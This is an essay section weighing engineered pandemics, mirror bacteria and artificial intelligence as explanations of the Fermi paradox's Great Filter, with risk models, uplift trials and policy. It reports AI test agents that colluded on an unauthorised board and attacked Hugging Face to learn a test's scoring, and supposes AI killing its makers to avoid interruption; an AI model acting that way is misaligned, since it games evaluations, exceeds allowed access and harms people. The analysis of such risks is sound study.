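Ending civilisation with nuclear weapons takes a large arsenal, but a contagious germ copies itself. If every infected person infected two others, about 32 rounds of infection would in theory carry a germ from one person to everyone on Earth. The equipment a biologist needs is also small, and hospitals and universities already own much of it, whereas a uranium enrichment plant is hard to hide and has few other uses. People also want the knowledge for good reasons, because learning to cure a genetic disease teaches them something about how to cause one.

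Engineered pandemics fit the minority argument better than nuclear weapons do, because biotechnology could raise the number of capable actors (E) from about two to thousands.

### Would every civilisation invent biotechnology?

A danger can explain the silence only if it arises almost everywhere, and Sotos argues that engineered pandemics would. Evolution needs a way to pass information to the next generation, and no copying process is perfect, so every evolved species should have inherited diseases. An intelligent species that wants to survive will try to cure them and will eventually learn to alter its own heredity. Sotos adds that medicine and public health would come first and cause a population boom. By the time a civilisation could design germs, its members would be numerous, crowded, mobile and all on one planet.

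The first part of this argument is convincing. A peaceful civilisation has little use for bombs but would still want to cure its sick. Earth's timing also fits, since biologists first spliced genes in the early 1970s, a few years after the first Moon landing. Exceptions could include a species that replaced its bodies with machines before it understood its genes, or one that lived in groups too scattered for disease to spread between them.

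The step from altering genes to ending civilisation is weaker. Sotos cites Cooper, who concluded from a theorem about computer viruses that no medical treatment can stop every possible germ. Sotos leaves open whether the theorem strictly applies to biology. Even if it does, some defences, such as a sealed door, stop germs without having to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. The fear of disease that makes biotechnology widely attractive would also push civilisations to build such defences.

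### What an attacker needs

Someone who wants to start a catastrophic pandemic needs to know what to make, have the practical skill to make it, and find a way to deliver it, and few people can do all three.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried biological weapons before it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The toxin was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people fell ill.

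Aum had money, years to work and members with scientific training. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the cult's difficulties through the accounts of insiders, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought that a trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe but that biology demanded "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult, and it was Aum's lack of skill that kept the public safe. Neither of these two agents normally spreads from person to person, so even a competent attack would not have started a pandemic.

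Bleek counts only one other known attempt by a non-state group or individual to make and spread weapons of this kind, the anthrax letters that were posted to American journalists and politicians in 2001 and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, but he died before any trial, and a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the sender had the skill that Aum lacked but used it on a small scale.

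States have had more of what an attacker needs. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* mentions the secret programmes of the Soviet Union and of South Africa under apartheid. The Soviet programme employed thousands of specialists and worked on contagious diseases. But governments usually want weapons they can control, and a contagious germ may spread back and kill their own people.

| Case | Intent | Knowledge and skill | Delivery | Outcome |
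|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Mass killing | Trained members, poor laboratory work | Crude spraying | No known human casualties from biological attacks |
| Anthrax letters | Disputed | Expert | Post | Five deaths |
| Soviet programme | Military use | Thousands of specialists | Military weapons | At least 66 deaths in a 1979 accident |

The Soviet deaths happened when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. Sotos cites a germ that spread much further. A laboratory had preserved it, and it caused a pandemic in the late 1970s. Its descendants circulated for 30 years. Such accidents can make a state dangerous even if it doesn't intend to destroy anything.

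After Aum's attacks, several prominent Americans predicted mass-casualty terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back at these forecasts about 25 years after the cult was active. The forecasts were wrong about the timing, but the record is too short to be very reassuring. Even if each of the two known biological attempts had a 50% chance of causing mass death, there was still a 25% chance that both would fail.

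The letters also allow a rough check on the trigger rate. Suppose that Sotos's 180,000 authors are typical of the number of experienced researchers since 1990, and that one of them carried out one attack. That gives about one attack per 6.5 million researcher-years, somewhat higher than the rate at which 180,000 capable actors would have a median survival time of 39 years. But whoever sent the letters did not try to end civilisation, so the rate of attacks meant to do that should be much lower, though nobody knows by how much.

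### What AI models add

AI models can supply knowledge and might supply some of the skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. One randomly assigned group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

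Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A gap this small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and its success rate at growing cells was 69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the group without AI. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Danzig's point about hands-on skill.

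The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to the models. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the laboratory was fully equipped and nobody had to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

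The minority argument depends more on how many people succeed than on the average benefit of AI. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks without a teacher. They were still far from being able to start a pandemic, but a low success rate is less reassuring when many people can try. If AI made 1.4 times as many people capable, a median survival time of 39 years would fall to about 28. That reduction would be serious, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people are already capable.

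No comparable laboratory results are available for the models of 2026, so most of the newer evidence comes from developers' tests of their own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed seven developers, of which only Anthropic had reported a trial measuring how much its model helped people with work on biological weapons. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon.

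In April 2026 Anthropic reported two further trials and a round of expert testing for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, none of the participants in the catastrophe trial produced a plan that expert graders considered both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out. The summary also gives the experts' median rating of the model's help as two out of four (Section 2). The experts found that the model saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights.

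The warnings grew stronger within two months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but as below the company's threshold for new ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It released the next version in September with additional biology safeguards for general users.

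Anthropic again concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this conclusion depends mostly on the model's failures in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. A later model may not have these weaknesses.

The weak result for novices and the warning about well-resourced groups are compatible. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts can do both. If so, AI will increase E first among people who already have laboratory skill, which is roughly the group Sotos counted.

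### Why pandemics leave survivors

A germ that spreads between people needs a steady supply of them. Let R be the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. As people recover or die, each new case finds fewer people left to infect, and the outbreak starts to shrink once the share still susceptible falls below 1/R. In the simplest model, where contacts become rarer as the population thins, the share *s* that never catches the disease satisfies:

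*s* = e^(−R(1 − *s*))

| People infected by each early case (R) | Share who escape infection | Number out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 360,000 |

These figures assume that everyone mixes freely and nobody takes precautions, but real populations mix less evenly. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa closed its ports and the territory recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Many infected people also survive. The 1918 pandemic killed around 3 per cent of humanity, and the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people.

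Natural diseases are an imperfect guide to engineered ones. Natural selection favors germs that spread, not germs that kill, but a designer could have other aims. That is why estimates of the risk from engineered germs are much higher than those for natural ones. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 for natural ones.

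The forecasting tournament that produced the nuclear war estimates also covered engineered pathogens. It again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

| Group | Engineered catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction through an engineered germ by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Biological risk experts | 3% | 1% |

Dividing the medians suggests that one in 80 such catastrophes would end in extinction by the forecasters' estimates, and one in three by the experts'. For nuclear war, the experts' ratio was only one in 15. They considered an engineered pandemic catastrophe less likely than a nuclear one, but far more likely to kill everybody if it happened. However, their estimate of the extinction risk from engineered pandemics is a hundred times the forecasters'.

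### Mirror life

A germ that could live without human hosts would not die out when it ran out of people to infect. The most worrying proposed example is a mirror bacterium. Many molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. All known organisms build proteins from "left-handed" parts and DNA from "right-handed" ones, and a mirror organism would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse too many molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

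In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that immune systems depend on molecules fitting together and might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature and inside bodies. They could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

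Such a bacterium could persist in soil and water after an outbreak, so a falling human population would not stop it. Birds might carry it to survivors on an island, and it might also ruin their crops. Medicines or resistant crops could protect some people and places, but Adamala and colleagues see no way to deploy them throughout the living world.

Nobody can fully test these fears without building the organism. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, scientists from the National University of Singapore stress that many of the risks are extrapolations, including the risk that mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who works on mirror molecules, supported caution but told Chemistry World, in *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts*, that he did not expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium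 in the foreseeable future.

Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away. Since then, The Straits Times reports, researchers at the University of Minnesota have built "SpudCell" from non-living chemicals. It can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell combines abilities that a builder of mirror life would need to engineer, though it is neither alive nor a mirror cell.

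So far scientists have held back from making mirror organisms, though some of those who signed the warning had wanted to make them. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that they knew of no scientist who still had that goal. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers backed their position after a meeting at Asilomar in California. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes this success to several favourable conditions: the field was small, its pioneers could change their minds, no company had invested in the dangerous goal, and no state had staked its position on achieving it first.

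These conditions may not last. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that some scientists may try to create it because they reject the evidence of danger or believe they can control the risks. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most confident laboratory determines the outcome. Built-in safeguards would not solve the problem, since Adamala and colleagues expect that others could remove them fairly easily once a mirror bacterium existed. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to renounce mirror life unconditionally and to work with China and other scientific powers before the first organism exists.

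*Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls the risks "extraordinarily high" and asks for an international forum to set red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms and for other research that makes germs more dangerous.

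The American policy leaves gaps, and no binding global ban exists. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, but stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Purely computational research remains legal and fundable unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the wider restrictions will weaken preparation for natural outbreaks.

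### Defences

Research rules are meant to keep dangerous germs from being created. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can add another barrier by screening orders and refusing to make dangerous sequences. In May 2025 the White House ordered a stricter replacement for its screening rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. That October, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After an update, it caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. A year later, the scientists in The Straits Times were still calling for screening as a safeguard against mirror life. Screening also depends on every supplier, since a careless one can fill an order that the others would refuse.

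Surveillance can give countries more time to respond once a germ is spreading. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from air travellers, before doctors notice a pattern. But countries have to share what they find. The member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing samples to a later annex, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board also warns that the tests public health laboratories use now might miss a mirror organism.

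Cleaner air and protective equipment can protect people from a germ that nobody has identified. Filters trap particles physically and ultraviolet light damages genetic material, so both should work on mirror bacteria too. An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case, so transmission must fall by more than two thirds if R is 3 and by more than nine tenths if R is 10. If air cleaning, respirators and isolation each halved transmission, together they would cut it by seven eighths, which is enough to stop a germ with an R of 3 but not one with an R of 10.

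These physical defences are still far from universal. In 2023, American ventilation engineers published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but it binds only those who adopt it. Respirators help only if the people who run power stations, water supplies and food deliveries have them when the outbreak starts. Neither measure would protect forests or open fields from a mirror bacterium.

### Pandemics and the four conditions

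Engineered pandemics meet the timing condition at least as well as nuclear war does, because designing a germ is probably much easier than building a settlement that can survive without its home planet. They could also strike more civilisations than nuclear war, because far more actors would be able to cause a pandemic. That would not hold if few people ever gained this ability, or if defences came first.

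An ordinary engineered germ is unlikely to end civilisation permanently. On Rodriguez's estimates, survivors would probably rebuild. A germ adapted to one species would also spare other animals, which might eventually produce another civilisation, and it would not harm machines. Even if Ord's one in 30 were the chance of final failure per century, the filter size would be only about 0.015 per century. If every civilisation faced that risk every century, about one in a million would remain after 41,000 years.

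A mirror bacterium could do more permanent damage, since it might outlast its first victims and attack many species at once. Many civilisations may also be able to build one, because any life made of one-handed molecules has a possible mirror image. But for it to be the Great Filter, nearly every civilisation would have to build and release one, and the only civilisation we know of noticed the danger at least a decade early and stopped.

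That restraint would have to last. If the annual chance of somebody building and releasing a lethal mirror organism were one in a thousand, about 82 per cent of civilisations would avoid a release for 200 years, but only one in 22,000 would avoid one for 10,000 years. A civilisation that soon learned to live in sealed habitats, with their own air and crops, would have much less to fear.

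## Artificial intelligence as a candidate filter

An artificial intelligence (AI) that outmatched its makers might be able to kill them and then settle the Galaxy, which a nuclear weapon or a pathogen could not do. AI could therefore be more dangerous to humanity than either of them and still explain less of why we see no sign of other civilizations.

### Garrett's race between AI and settlement

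In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy and that all of them develop AI early on. In his scenario, artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly surpasses its makers' abilities, then follows.

AI becomes dangerous before superintelligence arrives, because rival groups will build it into their weapons and defences to get ahead of one another. Such systems decide so quickly that a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended, possibly to nuclear war. A superintelligence would then improve too fast for its makers to supervise. Living beings use energy and space that it could devote to computing, so it might kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging people with machines would save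 them, since bodies are slow, fragile and hard to maintain.

Garrett thinks living on several planets would help. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the failure, and remote outposts could test advanced systems without risking everybody. But AI improves with data and processing power, while space travel has to overcome limits on energy and materials. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries, and he expects the same gap in every civilisation.

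Settling other planets is a weaker defence against AI than against a germ. A radio message takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so hostile software could reach a settlement there almost as easily as it could reach another city on Earth. A superintelligence could also build rockets to get there physically.

### A lifetime of 100 to 200 years

If AI ends civilisations before they settle other planets, Garrett reasons, the lifetime L in Drake's equation is about 100 to 200 years. He sets the product of the astronomical terms at 0.1 and, optimistically, the product of the terms for life, intelligence and technology at 0.1 as well. This gives:

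N ≈ 0.01 × L

The Galaxy would then hold one or two communicating civilisations at a time, which fits the failure of radio searches to find any.

In The Conversation, Garrett puts a civilisation's lifetime at less than 100 years. He counts the 80 years from 1960, when humanity became able to exchange signals between stars, to 2040, when he estimates superintelligence will arrive. This is the time a civilisation takes to build superintelligence. Garrett assumes that the civilisation ends soon afterwards, so the figure can't be evidence that it does.

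The match with the radio searches adds little support, because those searches have covered so little of the Galaxy that they would probably have missed civilisations even if there were many more of them. L could also be far longer if civilisations rarely arise, as is true of Rahvar and Rouhani's 5,000-year limit.

Garrett's optimistic values also make the great silence harder to explain. They imply that a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every century, or 100 million over ten billion years. If even one in a million had escaped, a hundred would have had the chance to settle the Galaxy. AI would need a filter size of about eight to explain the silence in our Galaxy alone.

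A year later Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, obtained the same one or two civilisations from a much happier story. He supposes that a civilisation's technology grows exponentially and that we can detect it only between two levels, K_min and K_max. Below the first its signals are too weak, and above the second it uses methods we don't recognise. The time it spends between them is:

Detection window = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

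Here α is the growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by technology's doubling time. Garrett assumes that a technology improves a millionfold before it becomes obsolete. That is about 20 doublings, so the window lasts about 20 doubling times.

| Doubling time | Detection window |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years |
| 25 years | 500 years |
| 5 years | 100 years |
| 1 year | 20 years |

If a window of 100 to 200 years replaces L, then N, the number of detectable civilisations, is again one or two. That number is compatible both with a Galaxy where AI kills its makers early and with one where AI makes them unrecognisable and they live on for a very long time. But the newer explanation accounts only for missing signals. A civilisation that kept growing for a million years would produce waste heat, which Garrett wants astronomers to look for, and might have reached the Solar System.

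### The AI would remain

Garrett notes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel because it could endure long journeys and harsh conditions. This undermines half of his scenario, since a superintelligence that wiped out its makers with a virus would inherit a planet full of industry and could begin to spread. The scenario can explain the silent sky only if the AI perishes too.

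Katja Grace, whose argument for a late filter appeared earlier, made this point in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010). A light cone here is the region that something could reach without travelling faster than light. She argued that a disaster may destroy humanity, or most of what people value, while leaving the path to colonising space open, and that a superintelligence would presumably colonise better than humans could. Neither a large great filter nor the self-indication assumption makes such a disaster more likely. Someone who accepts that assumption should therefore worry more, relative to AI, about disasters that leave nothing able to colonise space.

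*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the absence of signs of alien civilisations as reassuring. It argues that, unless humanity is unique, something limits the growth of civilisations like ours, so we have no good reason to fear AI that consumes resources without end. It accepts that this limit might be self-annihilation.

The reassurance this offers depends on the size of the past filter. Suppose advanced AI usually leads to one of three outcomes, and we start with no idea which: its makers keep control and expand, AI replaces them and expands, or nobody expands. All three outcomes remain possible if the past filter is large enough to explain the silence, but otherwise only the third does.

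| Initial chance that the past filter explains the silence | Makers expand | AI replaces them and expands | Nobody expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 8% | 8% | 83% |

The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is evidence against a future in which AI kills us and spreads through space, but it is equally strong evidence against a good future in which we settle other stars, so it doesn't show which is more likely. If Sandberg and colleagues are right that we may well be alone, it barely changes the probability of either.

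### AI that destroys its makers and then fails

The simplest reply to the objection is that the AI also dies. Garrett's article in The Conversation describes nations that give military power to competing AI systems, which then fight a war that destroys them and everyone else. An AI could also shut down because it killed the people who run its power stations and chip factories before it could do their work itself.

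This could happen only while AI is able to end civilisation but still unable to maintain its own industry. A system good at planning would have good reason to wait until it no longer needed people, so the most likely causes are a war or a system that does great damage without foreseeing the consequences. Such disasters would have to be extremely common to produce a filter of size six. The risk would have to be about 50 per cent a year if the vulnerable period lasted 20 years, or 13 per cent a year if it lasted a century.

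A clumsy AI would also be less likely to kill everybody, and survivors could rebuild.

### AI that stays at home

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested another answer to the Fermi paradox in Scientific American in 2024. They claimed that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes this claim but objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. The post concludes that either these disasters destroy the machines too, or humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to reach this stage.

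The objection is strong, though an AI could kill without being aggressive. A system with a limited task might kill people because they could interrupt it, then do nothing beyond that task. But more energy and backups elsewhere would help it protect almost any task, so a limited goal doesn't guarantee that it won't expand. Rees and Livio's premise is also doubtful, since natural selection applies to self-copying machines too.

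*Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* (2023) describes the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom's proposal that morality would restrain AI. He treats morality as an adaptation to problems of cooperation that helps a population survive in the long term. An AI restrained in this way would also be less likely to kill its makers, so the proposal could explain why we see no alien civilizations without giving us much to fear.

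Machines might also spread without disturbing other life. In most of the simulations in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), artificial intelligence comes to predominate in the Milky Way, spreading orders of magnitude faster than its makers. On the paper's admittedly speculative assumptions, it would see unrelated life as neither a threat nor a resource, and would either ignore us or study us. But even machines that ignored us could take apart asteroids or dim stars, so they would stay hidden only if they also used very little matter and energy.

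### Popov and Ivliev on what a rational AI would do

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed that civilisations stop wanting to expand once AI helps to run them. As Ivliev summarises the argument, a complex civilisation delegates more and more of its decisions to AI. If prestige and romance were its main reasons for conquering the Galaxy, rational advice would end the plan. This future filter would stop expansion without requiring anyone to die.

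Ivliev agrees that AI might reject flags and empires. But whether expansion is rational depends on one's goals, and a civilisation that wants to preserve its life and knowledge has good reason to keep backups around other stars. He writes the condition as:

pV > c

V is the value the civilisation places on its long-term survival, p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy the civilisation if it were all in one place, and c is the cost of the backup programme. Small probes cost so little that almost any positive p and V would justify them.

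The inequality leaves out two things. A backup has to work, and the programme must not cause the catastrophe it insures against, for example by letting self-copying machines escape control. If q is the chance that the backup works and r is the chance that the programme itself causes a catastrophe, the condition becomes:

pqV > c + rV

When r is larger than p × q, the programme is a bad idea even if it costs nothing. If p is one in a thousand and q is one in a hundred, r would have to be below one in 100,000 for the programme to be worthwhile. A cautious AI could therefore refuse to send self-copying probes for reasons unrelated to prestige, although Ivliev's limits on copying would make r smaller.

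His better argument is that every civilisation would have to refuse. Civilisations may have different values, and AI would not remove those differences. One old civilisation that wanted backups would be enough to undermine Popov's explanation, which has the same weakness as every other explanation that depends on choice.

Ivliev expects the backups to be small, inconspicuous probes that hibernate, use little energy and avoid living worlds. This weakens his inference that nobody within reach of us ever built an AI industry in space, because the harder the probes are to detect, the weaker the evidence from not having found any. Suppose the probability that a dormant probe lies in the Solar System was initially 50 per cent. If past searches had a 1 per cent chance of finding it, their failure lowers that probability only to 49.7 per cent. Ivliev acknowledges that such searches remain underdeveloped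 and suggests looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits.

Even if he is right about the absence, AI is not necessarily what destroys civilisations. He thinks the hard part may be the whole transition to industry in space, which requires a civilisation to control its AI, govern its technology and build fully automated factories.

### More capable actors, human and artificial

AI can bring about a catastrophe without taking control. If people use it to start a war or design a pathogen, it leaves no expanding machine behind, so Grace's objection doesn't apply. The danger then depends on the number of capable actors (E) and their trigger rate (P). AI raises E by giving more people dangerous abilities, as it may already be doing for people with laboratory skills. It could raise P by giving leaders less time to check whether a warning is real.

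AI systems may also become capable actors. Developers can use a single model to run thousands of agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. If a million copies could each end civilisation and acted independently, they would count the same in the survival formula as a million people with that ability.

But copies of one model share their flaws. Suppose developers replace the model every year, and one model in a hundred has a defect that leads its copies to set off the catastrophe. The median survival time is then about 69 years, whether there are ten copies or ten million. A tester who examined a thousand copies would learn little more about the defect than one who examined a single copy thoroughly. However, a developer who finds the defect in time can withdraw every copy, which no government can do with reckless people.

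An attack in July 2026 gave some evidence of how such agents behave together. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

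The agents organised a large joint action that nobody had asked for, so trigger rates for single agents may understate the danger from many agents together. About 500 agents did not join, so copies don't always act together. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same month, the attack took place on 11–13 July and the discovery that its agents were probably responsible came a week later, on 20 July, which is a long delay if the damage spreads quickly.

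None of this comes close to the power to end civilisation. The agents broke into one company to get information about a test, using computers that people supplied and could switch off. E, as defined here, did not rise in July 2026.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

Garrett's race depends on how quickly AI becomes able to act and improve without people. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length.

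AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both results.

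Physical independence is much further off. Ivliev points out that humanity has no system that can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth, and he guesses that a self-sustaining AI industry there is 50 to 200 years away. Companies have begun to plan parts of such an industry. In June 2026 SpaceX presented a satellite that would serve as a small data centre, the first design for a planned constellation of up to a million. Ivliev treats such plans as commercial ambitions that proven engineering does not yet support.

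Garrett seems right that AI is advancing faster than space settlement. But AI is also far better at working with software than at keeping itself running. If that gap persists, there may be a period in which an AI could do enormous damage but would not survive long afterward.

### What experts estimate and sceptics doubt

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten, higher than for any other danger he considered. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

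The forecasting tournament that covered nuclear war and pandemics also included questions about AI. A catastrophe again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction through AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| AI risk experts | 12% | 3% |

The forecasters thought that about one in six AI catastrophes would kill everyone, compared with one in 50 for nuclear war and one in 80 for engineered germs. Both groups made their estimates in 2022, before the release of GPT-4.

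These estimates concern what may happen to people, so they include futures in which AI kills or rules humanity and then spreads through space. Those futures would add nothing to the great filter. Ord's one in ten would be a filter of size 0.05 if AI never expanded after such a catastrophe, but only 0.004 if it expanded after nine in ten of them.

Some people doubt that AI would turn on its makers. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace discusses reasons to think that superhuman systems may not pursue goals single-mindedly and that their goals may not be bad for us. A system that does each task well and has no further goals has no reason to remove anybody. Modern AI also seems fairly good at working out what people mean. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. The agents of July 2026, for example, could presumably have worked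 out that OpenAI did not want them to attack an outside company.

Ellery doubts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. He argues that they are suited to the human social world but have no senses or limbs to connect their symbols to physical things. He expects more from systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. His argument casts more doubt on whether language models could settle the Galaxy than on whether they could do harm. The attack on Hugging Face didn't require limbs, but running a mine or a chip factory without people would. If Ellery is right, language models are less likely to become a superintelligence that expands, and an AI disaster is more likely to leave the Galaxy silent.

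### AI and the four conditions

AI meets the timing condition well. Computers are useful for almost everything, including designing spacecraft, so most civilisations would probably develop AI before they could live away from their home planet.

Artificial intelligence could also endanger nearly every civilisation, because even a peaceful one has reasons to build it. But it would work as a filter only if the makers and their machines almost never went on to expand. With Garrett's optimistic values, if either had expanded in just one case in a hundred, our Galaxy alone would have seen a million expansions.

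It is hard for an AI disaster to end a civilization permanently and also leave the sky silent. An AI strong enough to hunt down every survivor is probably strong enough to run its own industry and leave the planet. An AI too weak to maintain itself is more likely to leave survivors, who can try again. AI could therefore explain the silence only if almost every such disaster fell between these two cases.

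An AI that took lasting control and kept itself and everyone else at home would meet both the permanence and silence conditions. Hanson doubted that any government could enforce a ban on expansion for long enough to explain the silence. A machine able to copy its goals exactly and repair its own errors might last much longer than a human government. But for this to be the filter, nearly every civilisation would have to end up under such an AI, and each AI would have to keep all its hardware around a single star.

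## What could carry a civilisation through

A civilisation's yearly danger is the number of capable actors (E) times the trigger rate (P) times the share of triggers that end the civilisation. A remedy can lower any of these three factors, or move some people to a place that the same disaster won't reach. Because the factors multiply, modest reductions in all three have a large combined effect. If the median survival time is 39 years, halving each factor cuts the yearly danger to an eighth and raises the median to about 310 years.

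### Fewer capable actors

The surest way to keep people from gaining a dangerous ability is never to invent it. Bostrom (2019), who set out the vulnerable world hypothesis, favours giving up a few especially dangerous lines of work. Using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also let a bomb-maker work in a smaller plant with less energy. Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because it would require nearly everyone on Earth to stop inventing, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

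Secrecy and controls on materials would fail against anything as easy to make as the bomb Bostrom imagines, built from glass, metal and a battery. But he sees an opportunity in the first years of a new technology, when only the staff of a few specialised laboratories may be able to use it. Screening job applicants at those laboratories could prevent a disaster while other defences are prepared.

### A lower trigger rate

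Another approach is to change what people want. Bostrom expects this to help little against weapons that anyone could use, where halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might cut the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent. In the survival formula, by contrast, halving the number of reckless actors almost doubles the median survival time.

The formula estimates how long it will take for an attack to come, assuming that one is enough. Bostrom instead asks whether a new weapon would devastate civilisation at all, when nobody knows how many attackers that would take. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers then changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, which has a probability of 5 to 10 per cent.

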